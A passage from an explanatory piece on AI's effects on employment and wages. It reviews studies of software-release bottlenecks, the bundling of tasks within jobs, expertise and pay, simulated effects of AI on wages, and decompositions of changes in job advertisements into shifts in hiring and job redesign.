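Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to the code review and release management that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so one is a poor replacement for the other.

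An elasticity that low puts a ceiling on the gains. If AI-written code, X, and human review, H, have equal weight and both start at 1, output at that stage is:

Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both the code and the review would double output. These figures assume that code and review have equal weights, but any weights would put a limit on output as long as people do the review and review no faster.

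The number of releases may understate the gain, since a team that publishes monthly could put more into each update without publishing more often. But consumers don't seem to use more software either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces in the study. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

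If each developer produced 30 per cent more and a company wanted the same number of releases, it would need 23 per cent fewer developers. Use of new apps has been flat, which suggests that demand could be weak enough to cause some job losses of this kind. But app marketplaces exclude the software that companies buy or build for their own operations, where demand may be much stronger.

### Will the bottleneck last?

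Part of the bottleneck in software is probably temporary. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20 per cent. The estimates suggest that autocomplete helped only with writing code, whereas agents help at later stages too. Agents that work on their own can already prepare a whole pull request, though a person still reviews it before it is merged.

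Longer chains of steps quickly become practical as AI gets more reliable. If AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes ten steps without an error in 60 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent, it does so in 90 per cent. A developer could then check one finished feature instead of many small changes. The 0.25 elasticity reflects how people and AI divided work until 2026, so it would no longer be a good guide.

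Other limits may last longer. Users have only so much time to try new apps, however good the code is. Someone also has to decide what to build and answer for failures. Garicano argues that AI could in principle acquire the legal and organisational standing to do this, but that the institutions that hold human managers to account took centuries to develop. These limits would preserve some human work, but not necessarily for as many developers as there are today.

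### Judging a bundle before the outcome is known

The distinction between strong and weak bundles has not predicted which jobs survive if it is applied only afterwards, when it can explain either outcome. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation. The United States still employs 1.6 million of them, and Silicon Continent now uses the job as an example of a strong bundle. It uses travel agents as an example of both kinds. Their employment has fallen by more than 60 per cent since the dot-com peak, which it explains by calling the booking work a weak bundle. The remaining agents plan expensive trips, which it counts as a strong bundle.

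Customer support is also hard to classify. The manager in Hangzhou described a job that was too costly to split, yet the number of call-centre jobs worldwide is below its 2023 peak, even though the Philippines has kept adding them. The manager's account and the global decline could both be true if the firm's calls were unusually difficult, or if chatbots took the simple calls and left fewer, harder ones for people. Someone using only the world total would probably have called the job a weak bundle, but might have called it a strong one using only the Philippine figures.

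Garicano acknowledged in his July talk that economists lack good research on which bundles of tasks will survive. To find out, researchers would have to measure how hard each job is to split, and do so before AI affects employment in that job. They could check whether some firms already divide the tasks between two people, how much time each hand-off takes, and whether the law requires one person to answer for the whole result. The chaining study comes closest so far, because the order of steps in a workflow doesn't depend on who later keeps a job, but it measures AI use rather than employment.

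*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) proposes another measure, which separates whether AI can do a task from whether a person must judge the result. In the paper's example, a 10 per cent fall in demand for human execution reduces total human labour by 7.5 per cent in one occupation and by 5.7 per cent in another where execution makes up less of the work. Researchers could use such scores to rank occupations now and compare the ranking with employment several years later.

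Comparing workers within the same occupation would be a sharper test. Radiologists who read scans remotely and never meet the patients would lose less context if scan reading became a separate task than those who work closely with patients and surgeons. If combining these tasks in one job protects radiologists, the remote readers should lose work first. If they do just as well as their colleagues, rising demand, legal rules or the limits of the software are better explanations.

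## Wages, expertise and movement between occupations

The United States has fewer accounting clerks than it had in 1980, but their pay has risen. Stock and inventory clerks also spent much of their time on routine tasks that computers could do, yet their numbers grew and their pay fell. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise* (2025), estimate the changes from census data:

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
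|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The number of accounting clerks fell by 31 per cent while their pay rose by 39 per cent. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175 per cent while their pay fell by 13 per cent. Average real pay across all workers rose by roughly a quarter over the same period.

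Much of this change does not show up in the wage bill. Employers had half a million fewer accounting clerks in 2018 than in 1980 but, if hours per worker stayed the same, spent only about 5 per cent less on their wages.

### The tasks that computers left

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Once software did this, more of their work was solving problems and making decisions, which take training. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications, compile inventories and calculate prices. Without those tasks, they mostly counted, stocked and weighed things, which most adults can learn to do quickly.

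The explanation assumes that a worker can do any task at or below her own level of expertise, but none above it. It also assumes that every occupation is a strong bundle, meaning that a worker has to do every task that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

In the model, expertise runs from 0 to 1 and workers are spread evenly along the scale. Automation starts with the easiest tasks on the scale and moves upwards. Every occupation also has some "generic" tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do but machines can't. The table is for an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, and uses Autor and Thompson's illustrative value for the number of generic tasks.

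| Machines can do tasks up to | Share of the occupation's tasks that machines do | Share of workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 100% |

Between 0.3 and 0.5, machines take over some of the occupation's easier tasks. The same people qualify as before, but each produces more, so pay rises. Once machines get past 0.6, only generic tasks are left. People with less expertise enter, and pay drops to the level of other jobs that anyone can do.

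Removing an occupation's inexpert tasks therefore raises its pay and reduces its employment relative to other occupations, while removing its expert tasks does the reverse. The model assumes that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above 1 and that machines are productive enough to raise pay in occupations they only partly automate.

At Ruth's company, the effect on analysts' pay would depend on whether drafting or checking reports takes more expertise. If drafting takes more, AI lets the company hire people who couldn't have written a report themselves, and pay falls. If checking takes more, pay rises. Hampole and colleagues' two measures, mean exposure and concentration, could be identical in both cases because they describe how much AI improves at each task, not how hard the task is for people.

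### Measuring expertise from the words in a job description

To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a score for the expertise that each task requires. They based it on the words in the task's description. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often and other people rarely mention, so a description that needs such words probably refers to specialised work. The score for a word starts from a standard index:

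Index = 10 × (log₁₀U + 4)

U is the word's frequency per million words, reduced if the word appears in only a few subjects. "Color" has an index of 61 and "luminance" has 30.5, so "luminance" is about 1,000 times rarer. The spread across subjects matters because rare words aren't always technical. "Elasticity" usually means the text is about economics, while "pernicious" could come from law, medicine or a novel.

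Autor and Thompson subtract the index from 100, so a higher score means more expertise. A task's score is the average score of its words, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks.

The method ignores what words mean, so it can rate mopping a floor as specialist work because "mop" is rare in print. Autor and Thompson partly correct for this with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. Even after the correction, dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. But the score alone accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 per cent in 2018, and it still predicts pay after controls for workers' education.

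### Matching the tasks of 1977 and 2018

Autor and Thompson next compared each occupation's tasks in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with those in the 2018 version of O\*NET. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used software to compare meanings, as Hampole and colleagues did, and treated two tasks as the same if their meanings were close enough. They chose the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

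A 1977 task with no match in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no match in 1977 counts as added. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch and gained the task of entering data into computer systems. Someone else might call both data entry and treat them as a match, so the number of removed and added tasks depends on the cut-off for a match.

How an occupation's average expertise changes depends on which tasks disappear. Suppose an occupation has three tasks with expertise scores of 1, 0 and −1, which average 0. Removing the easiest task raises the average to 0.5, while removing the hardest lowers it to −0.5. The occupation loses a third of its tasks either way, so the number of tasks and their average expertise can change independently.

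The results cover 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows the estimated changes per decade, comparing occupations in the same broad group.

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Pay and employment both rise when an occupation gains tasks, as they would if employers wanted more workers. But when its tasks come to require more expertise, pay rises and employment falls, as would happen if fewer people qualified for the work.

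The directions of these correlations fit the theory, but the change in expertise alone explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth between occupations and less than 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth. Because these are correlations, something else may have changed an occupation's tasks, pay and employment at the same time.

### A closer test, with routine tasks

Autor and Thompson came closer to a causal test by relying on the fact that computers mainly replaced routine tasks. About two-thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with 17 per cent of the added ones. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if every routine task on its 1977 list had disappeared. This prediction uses only the 1977 list, so later events cannot affect it.

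Relative pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. This could explain why pay has not consistently fallen in occupations with many routine tasks, even though they have lost employment since the 1980s. If routine tasks were the hard part of some jobs and the easy part of others, computers would have lowered pay in the first group and raised it in the second.

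The evidence on employment is much weaker. Across 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no clear relationship with employment. A strong relationship appears only when Autor and Thompson exclude four occupations that shrank drastically: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines. They attribute these declines to automation and international trade. In their model, every occupation keeps some tasks that only people can do, so the model cannot account for a job that machines take over almost completely.

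The 300 occupations also exclude typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all of their 1977 tasks counted as routine, which left none to score. The theory may therefore be a poor guide to jobs in which AI can do nearly everything. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### Did companies simply need less bookkeeping?

Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the accounting clerks. Software let each clerk handle more accounts, and companies may not have wanted much more bookkeeping, however cheap it became. Employment would then have fallen because demand was saturated, not because fewer people qualified. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming a demand elasticity above 1.

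Saturated demand may explain the fall in employment better than expertise does. In the model, an occupation that keeps its hardest tasks keeps the same number of workers, and shrinks only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Removing a clerk's easy tasks does not disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones. An outright loss of 510,000 jobs therefore needs a further cause, such as new and harder tasks or lower demand for clerks. Autor and Thompson's data don't clearly show whether an occupation has kept its hardest tasks, because they measure the average expertise of its tasks, while entry in the model depends on the hardest one.

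Higher pay does not rule out saturated demand either. If companies needed fewer clerks and kept the most skilled, average pay would rise even if no clerk got a raise.

Demand alone explains the case of inventory clerks less well, because their employment grew rapidly while their pay fell. Companies that wanted more warehouse work would have hired more clerks, but that would normally raise pay. The fall in pay suggests that more people were able or willing to do the job, possibly because its tasks had become simpler. A decline in workers' bargaining power could also have held down pay.

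### An occupation's average wage and a worker's wage

Suppose ten of the 20 analysts at Ruth's company earn $25 an hour and the other ten earn $35, for an average of $30. If eight of the lower-paid analysts leave, the average rises to $33.33, though nobody has had a raise. The eight may earn less in their next jobs, but the analysts' average won't include those losses.

Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the same kind of worker earns. They found signs of both but could not reliably estimate how much each contributed. The rise from $13.07 to $18.17 therefore doesn't show what happened to people who were accounting clerks in 1980. Many had left the occupation or retired by 2018, so the average doesn't include their later pay.

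Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, divide the change in an occupation's average wage into two parts: the change in what its original workers could earn there, and the effect of different people doing the job. In their simulation of large language models' effects, average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, largely because different people work there. Many of the original workers leave and earn less than before.

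The clerks' pay and employment were observed, whereas Freund and Mann simulate AI's effects. They estimate people's skills from their actual careers, then calculate what those people would earn if language models took over certain tasks.

### Working out what people are good at

To predict who would gain, Freund and Mann need to know how good each worker is at each task, including tasks the worker rarely does now. No survey records this, so they infer it from pay and job choices. For example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has worked as both, her pay as an engineer indicates how well she codes, and her pay as an economist then indicates how well she writes. If she has only worked as an economist, she is probably not a good enough programmer to prefer engineering.

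Freund and Mann apply this reasoning to 6,033 Americans whom a government survey followed from 1979 to 2018. They group about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 types and use a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They then look for the distribution of skills that makes the observed careers most likely. The time estimates may be a weak point, though Freund and Mann checked them against O\*NET's importance ratings and a survey of German workers.

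In the model, a worker's log pay is:

Log pay = occupation's base level + Σ (share of time on a task × log skill in that task) + chance

When AI takes over a task, the worker spends more time on her other tasks, in proportion to the time she already spent on each. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Daniel each split their time equally between drafting and checking. Ruth is better at drafting and Daniel at checking.

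| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Log skill in drafting | 0.2 | 0 |
| Log skill in checking | 0 | 0.2 |
| Contribution of skills to log pay, before AI | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution after AI takes over drafting | 0 | 0.2 |
| Effect on pay | −9.5% | +10.5% |

Ruth and Daniel had the same job, pay and exposure to AI, but Ruth loses and Daniel gains. Freund and Mann call this the job-transformation effect. AI also changes the occupation's base level, equally for both of them, by raising output per worker, taking over part of the work and changing the price of the output.

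In Autor and Thompson's model, by contrast, everyone in an occupation earns the same because all workers who qualify for it are equally productive. Freund and Mann's model doesn't rank workers on a single scale of expertise, so Ruth can be better than Daniel at one task and worse at another.

### Why some exposure helps and a lot of exposure hurts

Freund and Mann (2026) updated the model so that prices respond when an occupation's output changes. For each of the 38 types of task, they assume that language models automate the share of detailed tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. In the updated model, this automation raises average pay for workers who start in moderately exposed occupations and lowers it for those who start in highly exposed ones.

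The reason is that people tend to choose jobs whose main tasks they are good at. If AI takes over a minor task, most workers can spend more time on what they do best. Someone who spent 10 per cent of her time on a task, and whose log skill was 0.2 lower there than in the rest of her work, would gain about 2 per cent. But in a highly exposed job, AI often takes over the task that made the job a good choice. If that task took half her time and her log skill was 0.2 higher there than in the rest, she would lose about 10 per cent. When Freund and Mann keep the mix of tasks fixed in the simulation, moderate exposure no longer has this advantage over low exposure.

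Effects vary widely around these averages, even within an occupation. The people who gain most and the people who lose most both stay in highly exposed jobs. Those who gain had chosen the job for the tasks that AI does not take over. For instance, a secretary who is good with visitors but slow with records would benefit if software kept the records.

Workers who lose pay because of AI stay in their occupations because their alternatives have become worse too. Someone who is good at processing records would normally move to another job that uses the same skill, but AI lowers the value of that skill there as well. Easier movement between occupations reduces pay losses in the model by Carpena and Galle, but it offers little protection if AI affects all the jobs a worker could readily enter.

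Some people gain by moving into highly exposed occupations that they had avoided because they were poor at the tasks AI now does.

The two versions of the study differ on who loses most. In the 2025 version, which held the price of each occupation's output fixed, people who leave highly exposed jobs lose most. In the 2026 version, some of the people who stay in those jobs do. In both versions, workers in the same job can fare very differently, so that finding looks more reliable than any claim about which group does worst.

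The model matches the size of each occupation more closely than its average pay. The correlation between simulated and actual values is 0.94 for employment shares but only 0.49 for average pay. Differences between occupations account for 13 per cent of the variation in pay in the model and 30 per cent in the data. The model includes no cost of changing occupation, and simulated workers change somewhat more often than real ones. Real workers may find it harder to escape a loss or to move into a job that AI has improved.

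### When AI makes a task easier

Freund and Mann's workers have fixed skills, and AI affects them only by taking over tasks. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers learn on the job and let AI change a task in three ways. It can automate the task, make everyone faster at it (augmentation), or reduce the skill it requires (simplification). An invented example shows how augmentation and simplification differ:

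| Reports written per week | Experienced analyst | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 5 |
| AI makes both 20% faster | 12 | 6 |
| AI makes reports easier to write | 11 | 9 |

The experienced analyst still writes twice as many reports as the beginner under augmentation, but she loses most of her advantage under simplification. Several experiments suggest that simplification is common. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, less skilled agents gained most from an AI assistant.

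Workers in this model choose an occupation each period. They consider its pay, the cost of switching and what they would learn there, since a job's skill requirements affect how fast their own skills grow. They learn from tasks that demand more skill than they have, so they learn less when AI simplifies those tasks. A beginner who can produce a good report with AI has less reason to learn how to write one. Average skill falls in the simulations, which cancels part of the gain from AI.

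Althoff and Reichardt simulate slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Average wages rise and wage inequality falls in all three scenarios. The table shows the moderate scenario, with inequality measured as the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th.

| | Everyone adopts AI | Adoption has a cost, highest for less skilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay | +28% | +0.3% |
| Pay inequality | −24% | −15% |

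For example, if a worker at the 90th percentile earned five times as much as one at the 10th, that ratio would fall to 3.8 with universal adoption and to 4.25 with adoption costs.

Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that used to be out of their reach. Automation and augmentation produce most of the increase in average pay but barely change inequality.

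As with the inventory clerks, the simulated occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls most, because more people can do the work when its tasks are simpler. The number of financial clerks and other administrative workers falls sharply, while construction and manufacturing occupations become more important.

People who enter an occupation can gain even if its relative wage falls. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that, with universal adoption of AI, current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 per cent rise in lifetime wages, and the least skilled gain most. Outcomes vary most among older workers, only some of whom happen to have skills that suit work with AI.

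### Why the two projections differ

Freund and Mann project much smaller pay changes. Averaged at each level of the pay distribution, the changes range from about −1 to +3 per cent, with low earners gaining slightly more than high earners. The change in an occupation's share of employment can be far larger, from a fall of around 30 per cent to a rise of around 20 per cent.

| | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt |
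|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Automates tasks | Automates, speeds up and simplifies tasks |
| Workers' skills | Fixed | Grow through work |
| Evidence on skills | Inferred from pay and job choices | Measured skills, matched to the skills each task requires |
| Productivity of AI | Just high enough to make automation worthwhile | Depends on the scenario for AI progress |

The assumption about productivity probably explains much of the gap in average pay. AI that is only just worth using saves little money that could be passed on in wages. Freund and Mann chose this assumption to study the effect of changing the mix of tasks, not to forecast how much AI will raise productivity. Althoff and Reichardt's scenarios allow much larger gains, including from AI that makes people faster at tasks they still do.

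Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI would raise average pay by 28 per cent if there were no adoption costs, but by only 0.3 per cent if today's costs persisted. They infer these costs from who uses AI now. Because use is growing quickly, the costs may be too high for projections over many years.

Both studies predict that low earners will gain relative to high earners, but for different reasons. In Freund and Mann's model, AI reduces the value of analytical skills, which high earners tend to have, and raises the value of social skills. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI lets less skilled workers do more jobs. Althoff and Reichardt also find that verbal skills lose the most value while mathematical skills keep much of theirs, a difference that a broad "analytical" category could hide.

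The two studies agree on inequality, but their results are not fully independent because both estimate their models from the same survey. Its participants were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. People starting work today may have different skills and may find it easier or harder to change occupation. Both studies also use language models to construct some of their measures of work.

Freund and Mann's model reproduces some past changes, such as the growing reward for social skills after 2000. But they estimated it from careers that include those years, so this does not test whether it can predict future changes. Althoff and Reichardt checked their ratings of AI against expert assessments, experiments and changes in job advertisements. Those checks support their assumptions about how AI affects tasks, but not the pay changes they calculate from those assumptions.

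Both models also assume competitive labour markets in which workers simply choose an occupation, so they leave out the time a displaced worker may spend looking for a job. Only observed job-finding rates can show how long that search takes. A direct test would have to follow the same people before and after AI changes their work, including those who leave the occupation.

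## Separating job redesign from shifts in hiring

Few datasets track workers' tasks over time, but job advertisements show what employers want from month to month, and most give both an occupation and a list of duties. If the average advertisement lists less work that AI could do, employers may be advertising fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI (an across-occupation change) or including less exposed work in the same jobs (a within-job change). Estimates of how much each contributed to recent falls in exposure vary widely. In a large US study, shifts in hiring accounted for only somewhat more of the fall than job redesign did. In Chinese data, shifts in hiring alone would have reduced exposure by twice as much as it actually fell.

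### Splitting a change into three parts

The usual method comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955 to compare death rates (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). A town with many old people can have a high death rate even if its residents are as healthy as people of the same age elsewhere, so Kitagawa separated the effect of a population's age mix from the effect of the death rate at each age.

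For job advertisements, let w be an occupation's share of all advertisements and E its average exposure. Average exposure across all occupations is the sum of w × E. If the share later changes by Δw and the exposure by ΔE, the occupation contributes:

(w + Δw)(E + ΔE) = wE + EΔw + wΔE + ΔwΔE

Subtracting the original wE and adding up all occupations gives:

Change in average exposure = Σ EΔw + Σ wΔE + Σ ΔwΔE

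The first sum is the composition effect, the change that would have occurred if only the mix of advertised jobs had shifted. The second is the within-group effect, the change that would have occurred if only the content of each job had shifted. The third is the interaction between these two effects.

Suppose there are two occupations, with exposure on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Share before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
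|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | 50% | 40% | 60 | 50 |
| Occupation B | 50% | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Average | | | 40 | 32 |

The composition effect is −0.1 × 60 for A plus 0.1 × 20 for B, or −4. The within-group effect is 0.5 × −10, or −5, all of it from A. These add up to −9, but the average fell by only 8, because the within-group effect weights A's fall in exposure by its old share of advertisements, 50 per cent, instead of its new share, 40 per cent. The interaction, −0.1 × −10, or +1, corrects for this.

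### Nine million job advertisements

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, applied this method to US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used data from Lightcast, which collects advertisements from more than 220,000 websites and had over 188 million for the period. They sorted these by occupation, industry and seniority into 25,349 groups, dropped the very small groups, and sampled 5 per cent of the advertisements in each remaining group for every half-year. The final sample contained 9.37 million advertisements.

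One language model then listed three to ten tasks from each advertisement, and a second rated each task E0, E1 or E2, using the definitions by Eloundou and colleagues and the same half credit for E2. Tasks requiring specialised skills counted double. An advertisement for a senior technical consultant to build web applications scored 0.87 out of 1, while one for a junior shop assistant scored less than 0.1. The models applied the same instructions to advertisements from every year, so a change in the average score comes from changes in the advertisements, not from better AI.

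Average exposure was about 0.40 in 2021. It rose, fell, partly recovered and then fell again:

| Quarter | Change from the 2021 average |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | +0.017 |
| First quarter of 2023 | +0.003 |
| Second quarter of 2023 | −0.002 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | −0.018 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −0.006 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −0.020 |

The lowest point was only about 5 per cent below the 2021 level. The early rise came mainly from hiring, as employers advertised more jobs in groups that were already highly exposed. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in both the mix of jobs and the content of comparable jobs pulled the average below its 2021 level.

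For the period since then, Wang and colleagues attribute 52 per cent of the fall to shifts in hiring, 39.5 per cent to redesign and 8.5 per cent to the interaction. They added up the size of each effect across quarters, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and divided by the total for all three, so the percentages are not exact shares of the fall. In the example above, this method would give 40 per cent to shifts in hiring, 50 per cent to redesign and 10 per cent to the interaction, even though the interaction raised the average. As shares of the actual fall of 8, the figures would be 50, 62.5 and −12.5 per cent respectively.

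The timing is also odd. Exposure dropped by 0.016 between the second and third quarters of 2023, which is most of the fall from the 2021 average to the lowest point. Wang and colleagues note that business versions of chatbots, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, became available around then, but they do not claim that these caused the drop. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise at the end of August, too late to affect most of that quarter's advertisements. Companies rarely redesign jobs across a whole economy in three months. A sharp change in hiring, or in which advertisements Lightcast collected, could produce such a sudden drop.

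### Senior and junior jobs

The split looks different at each level of seniority:

| | Shifts in hiring | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advertisements | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

Lightcast labels an advertisement junior or senior only if the wording makes this clear, and labels the rest intermediate. About 87 per cent of the sample is labelled intermediate, so the overall result mostly describes jobs of unstated seniority.

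Wang and colleagues conclude that senior jobs adjusted earlier and mainly through hiring, while junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix. But redesign accounts for a smaller share of the change among junior jobs than among senior ones, so the junior mix is broader only because the interaction between redesign and hiring is large. Junior hiring tended to grow in groups where exposure was falling and shrink in groups where it was rising, and both patterns lower average exposure.

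The timing of the shift in senior hiring is evidence against attributing the whole change to AI. Hiring began to shift away from the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. The Federal Reserve had just started to raise interest rates, and Wang and colleagues cite research by Iscenko and Millet that dates the decline in job advertisements for exposed occupations to about the same time.

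### The Oaxaca–Blinder check

Kitagawa's method shows how much the mix of groups matters, but not whether occupation, industry or something else about the mix is responsible. For this, Wang and colleagues used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973 to study pay gaps. It starts with a regression that estimates how exposure varies with each characteristic of a job. The change in average exposure then has two parts:

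Explained part = change in average characteristics × their original link to exposure

Unexplained part = everything else

If occupation is the only characteristic in the two-occupation example, the explained part is −4, the same as the composition effect. The unexplained part is also −4, the sum of the within-group effect (−5) and the interaction (+1). Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method and that the two match exactly only under narrow conditions.

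Wang and colleagues found that average exposure fell by 0.015, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. Changes in the jobs' characteristics explain 0.010 of this drop, or about two-thirds, and occupation accounts for roughly 90 per cent of the explained part. Remote work made a small contribution because remote jobs are more exposed than others and their share of advertisements fell from 6.1 to 5.1 per cent. Among senior jobs, exposure fell by 0.024, and changes in characteristics explain about three-quarters of that.

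This supports the finding that shifts between occupations were the largest single source of the fall. It is weaker support for the size of the redesign effect, because the unexplained third depends on which characteristics the regression includes, and Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting it as redesign.

### Finer categories can turn redesign into hiring

A within-group effect can reflect shifts in hiring as well as job redesign if a group combines different jobs. Suppose occupation A in the example includes analysts who draft reports, with an exposure of 80, and analysts who check them, with an exposure of 40. Neither job changes, but companies advertise fewer drafting jobs and slightly more checking jobs.

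| | Share before | Share after | Exposure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting analysts | 25% | 10% | 80 |
| Checking analysts | 25% | 30% | 40 |
| Occupation B | 50% | 60% | 20 |

The average still falls from 40 to 32, and occupation A as a whole still falls from 60 to 50. With three groups, however, the composition effect is −12 + 2 + 2, or −8, and the within-group effect is zero. The apparent redesign of occupation A was a shift in hiring between two kinds of job. The result depends on how finely jobs are categorized, since all change would count as redesign if the whole economy were one category and none would if every advertisement had its own.

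Jobs within an occupation vary enough for this to matter. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, analysed 752.6 million advertisements from China's five leading recruitment platforms. Bookkeeping makes up 68 per cent of the tasks in advertisements for the lowest-paid accountants, but 49 per cent in those offering 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month. Among production workers, average exposure rises from about 0.17 in the lowest pay band to 0.48 in the highest band the researchers considered reliable, where the work is often documentation and coordination rather than assembly. If a tenth of all advertisements for production workers moved from the lowest band to that one, the occupation's exposure would rise by about 0.03, more than the entire fall in US exposure, without any job changing.

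Finer groups do not always change the result. When Chen and colleagues also divided each occupation by industry, producing 22,338 groups, the within-group effect stayed almost exactly the same. But low-paid and high-paid accountants may work in the same industry, so this check does not cover the variation by pay that they found. Wang and colleagues' groups account for both industry and seniority, which should remove some hidden shifts in hiring from their redesign figure. Some probably remain, especially since the intermediate group is so broad.

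### The starting point matters too

The choice of base period affects the result in two ways. The first is arithmetical. A researcher can value the shift in hiring at old or new exposures, and redesign at old or new shares. All the rows below describe the same fall from 40 to 32.

| Method | Shifts in hiring | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old exposures and old shares | −4 | −5 | +1 |
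| New exposures and new shares | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Old exposures, new shares | −4 | −4 | none |
| New exposures, old shares | −3 | −5 | none |
| Average of old and new for both | −3.5 | −4.5 | none |

Hiring accounts for half of the fall in the third row and three-eighths in the fourth. The interaction changes sign between the first two rows. A manual from the US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* series favors methods without an interaction because their results are easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues also used the method in the last row and found a similar pattern, so their conclusion does not seem to depend on the choice of method.

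The choice of starting year probably matters more. Wang and colleagues measured everything from 2021, but exposure peaked in early 2022, mainly because hiring had shifted towards exposed jobs. Measured from that peak, the fall to mid-2025 would have been 0.037 instead of 0.020, and it would have included the reversal of that earlier shift. As a rough calculation, if hiring caused the entire early rise and half of the later fall below the 2021 level, it would account for almost three-quarters of the fall from the peak. Measured from the last quarter of 2023, the fall would be only 0.002.

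One reason the Oaxaca–Blinder check gave a larger role to the mix of jobs may be that its starting period includes most of 2022, when that mix was unusually exposed.

### Other data, other splits

Three more results show how far the answer depends on the data and the question:

| | What changed | Between occupations | Within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs' *The Tasks You Won’t See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025) | Exposed share of advertised tasks, 29% to 25.5% | 84% of the fall | 16% of the fall |
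| Chen and colleagues | Average exposure in China, −0.012 | −0.024 | +0.012 |
| Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) | Mix of activities that workers do, year on year | 10% of the change | 90% of the change |

The first row covers early 2022 to early 2025, so it starts near the peak in the US data. This would tend to raise the share attributed to shifts in hiring, though Revelio Labs also uses its own occupations and list of exposed tasks. Redesign was much larger than average in some occupations. In advertisements for data and document clerks, the share of tasks exposed to AI fell by 8.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024.

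In China, between late 2023 and April 2026, employers advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but the work they described within a given occupation became slightly more exposed. Chen and colleagues also found that an occupation whose exposure was 0.1 higher lost about 12 per cent of its share of advertisements, while a broad type of task whose exposure was 0.1 higher lost about 8 per cent of its share of mentions. Exposed tasks declined more slowly because they also appear in occupations that did not shrink. The researchers found no general tendency for the surviving occupations to drop exposed tasks.

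The first and last rows, both from the same company, can differ without contradicting each other because the tracker uses people's online work profiles to measure how much the mix of activities has changed since a year earlier, not how exposed those activities are to AI. If half of all analysts replaced drafting with an equally exposed task, the mix would change a great deal but average exposure would stay the same. Increases and decreases in exposure can also cancel out. The within-occupation share of 90 per cent is therefore weak evidence about whether people are moving away from work that AI can do. It does fit the older newspaper evidence from Atalay and colleagues, who also measured changes in the kinds of task and found most of them within occupations.

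### What an accounting split cannot settle

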